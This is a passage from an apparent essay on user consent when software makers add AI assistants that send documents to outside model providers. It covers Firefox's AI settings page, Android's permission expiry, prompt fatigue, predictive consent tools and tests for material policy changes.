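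The rule would make the PDF maker ask before sending a contract to Tarn AI, but its third-party requirement wouldn't apply if the maker ran the model itself. The rule also doesn't cover a program that the woman downloaded from the maker's own website. And a reviewer sees the app but not the server behind it, so the maker could later forward her text to a different company without submitting an update.

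Mozilla instead added a settings page for AI features to its Firefox browser in version 148, released in February 2026. The page lets people block "current and future" generative AI features all at once or control each one separately, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. Help Net Security's *Firefox to let users manage and block AI features* lists translation, image descriptions in PDFs, tab grouping, link previews and a sidebar for chatbots from several companies. The page also labels which features run on the device and which send data elsewhere, according to Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026).

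Privacy Guides also reported that Firefox blocks the AI features by default. This seems unlikely, because Mozilla describes a switch for people who want nothing to do with AI, and they would hardly need one if the features were already blocked. The switch is probably off by default, so people who never open the settings get whatever default Mozilla chose for each feature.

The word "future" lets someone refuse features that don't exist yet. The ICO rejects consent given in that way, but advance refusal is easier to justify because a person who has refused too much can turn a feature on later. As Wijesekera and colleagues point out, she can't take back data that an app has already received. A standing refusal also spares her every later question. However, it works in only one program, so the woman would need a similar switch in her PDF reader, her mail program and her phone.

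Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has withdrawn an app's permissions if the user hasn't opened it for a few months, and the app has to ask again when she returns. This barely interrupts her, because she sees the question only for apps she has started using again. The rule does little about retrofitted assistants, though, since makers mostly add them to programs that people use every week. A PDF reader could apply the same rule to its assistant alone, turning off automatic summaries for someone who hasn't opened one in three months.

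### The objection from too many prompts

The app store experiment by Vance and colleagues showed that asking more questions can make each answer worse. Hutton and Henderson describe a trade-off between burden (the time and thought that consent takes) and accuracy (how closely the result fits what a person wants). A single agreement at installation has the lowest burden, but nobody can tell how accurate it is.

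One study tried to capture consent more accurately and with less burden by asking Facebook users about sharing particular items with researchers, and stopping as soon as a person's answers clearly matched what most people accept. For 27.7% of participants, this cut the burden by 41.1% and still predicted their wishes with 96.5% accuracy. The method therefore works well for a minority, but people with unusual views had to answer every question.

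Wijesekera and colleagues did better with software that learns from a user's answers and those of other people. After 12 prompts, it predicted people's choices with 96.8% accuracy. But the software sends information about the user's behaviour to a server every few prompts, so this privacy tool would itself need their consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* adds that users can't see what such predictions are based on. A wrong guess about a medical letter would also be harder to excuse than one about a weather app.

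A simpler answer is to ask only about changes that matter. Robol and colleagues assume in their simulation that an organisation issues a new policy every 90 days and asks again each time. At that rate, someone with ten assistants would get about 40 questions a year. If one policy change in four widened a data flow, asking only about those changes would cut the total to about ten, or about three if she used only three of the assistants. The one-in-four figure is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for these questions to become as routine as cookie banners.

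The procedure is weakest where the maker decides whether a change matters, because a maker that expects many refusals has an incentive to call the change minor. The procedure therefore uses four fixed tests, which leave less room for argument than the phrase "material change". Fixed tests will also catch some changes that few people care about. If the maker switched model companies three times in a year, a user would have to answer three nearly identical questions and would probably not read the third.

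The maker could reduce this by asking once for a narrower kind of permission, to use "a company that runs the model for us, deletes your text after answering and may not train on it". If it then switched to another company on the same terms, it would change the name on the label and show a short notice. It would ask again only if the new company's terms were looser. Users who object to a particular company, or to the country where it works, would have to spot the notice. For a contract or a medical letter, the maker could reasonably let them choose to approve every change.

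Some people doubt that individuals should keep answering consent requests. Hutton and Henderson report an argument by Steinsbekk and others that medical researchers needn't ask donors again each time they reuse a sample for a similar study, because repeated requests shift ethical judgment from review boards to donors. Most software makers have no such board. *From Clicks to Consensus* proposes an assembly of randomly chosen people who would hear from the company and its critics, then decide for everyone affected whether to consent and on what conditions. Nobody has yet tried this for a product's data handling. An assembly could suit the question of whether replacing one model company with another is a material change, since that affects all users alike, but it can't decide whether a particular person wants to send a particular letter.

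Makers can also measure whether their consent prompts work. The day after a sample of users agrees to send a document, the program could ask them where it went. The prompt worked if most can name the recipients, or at least know that the text left the laptop. If most think that nothing left, the maker has recorded a new agreement, but those users still believe what they did in 2018.
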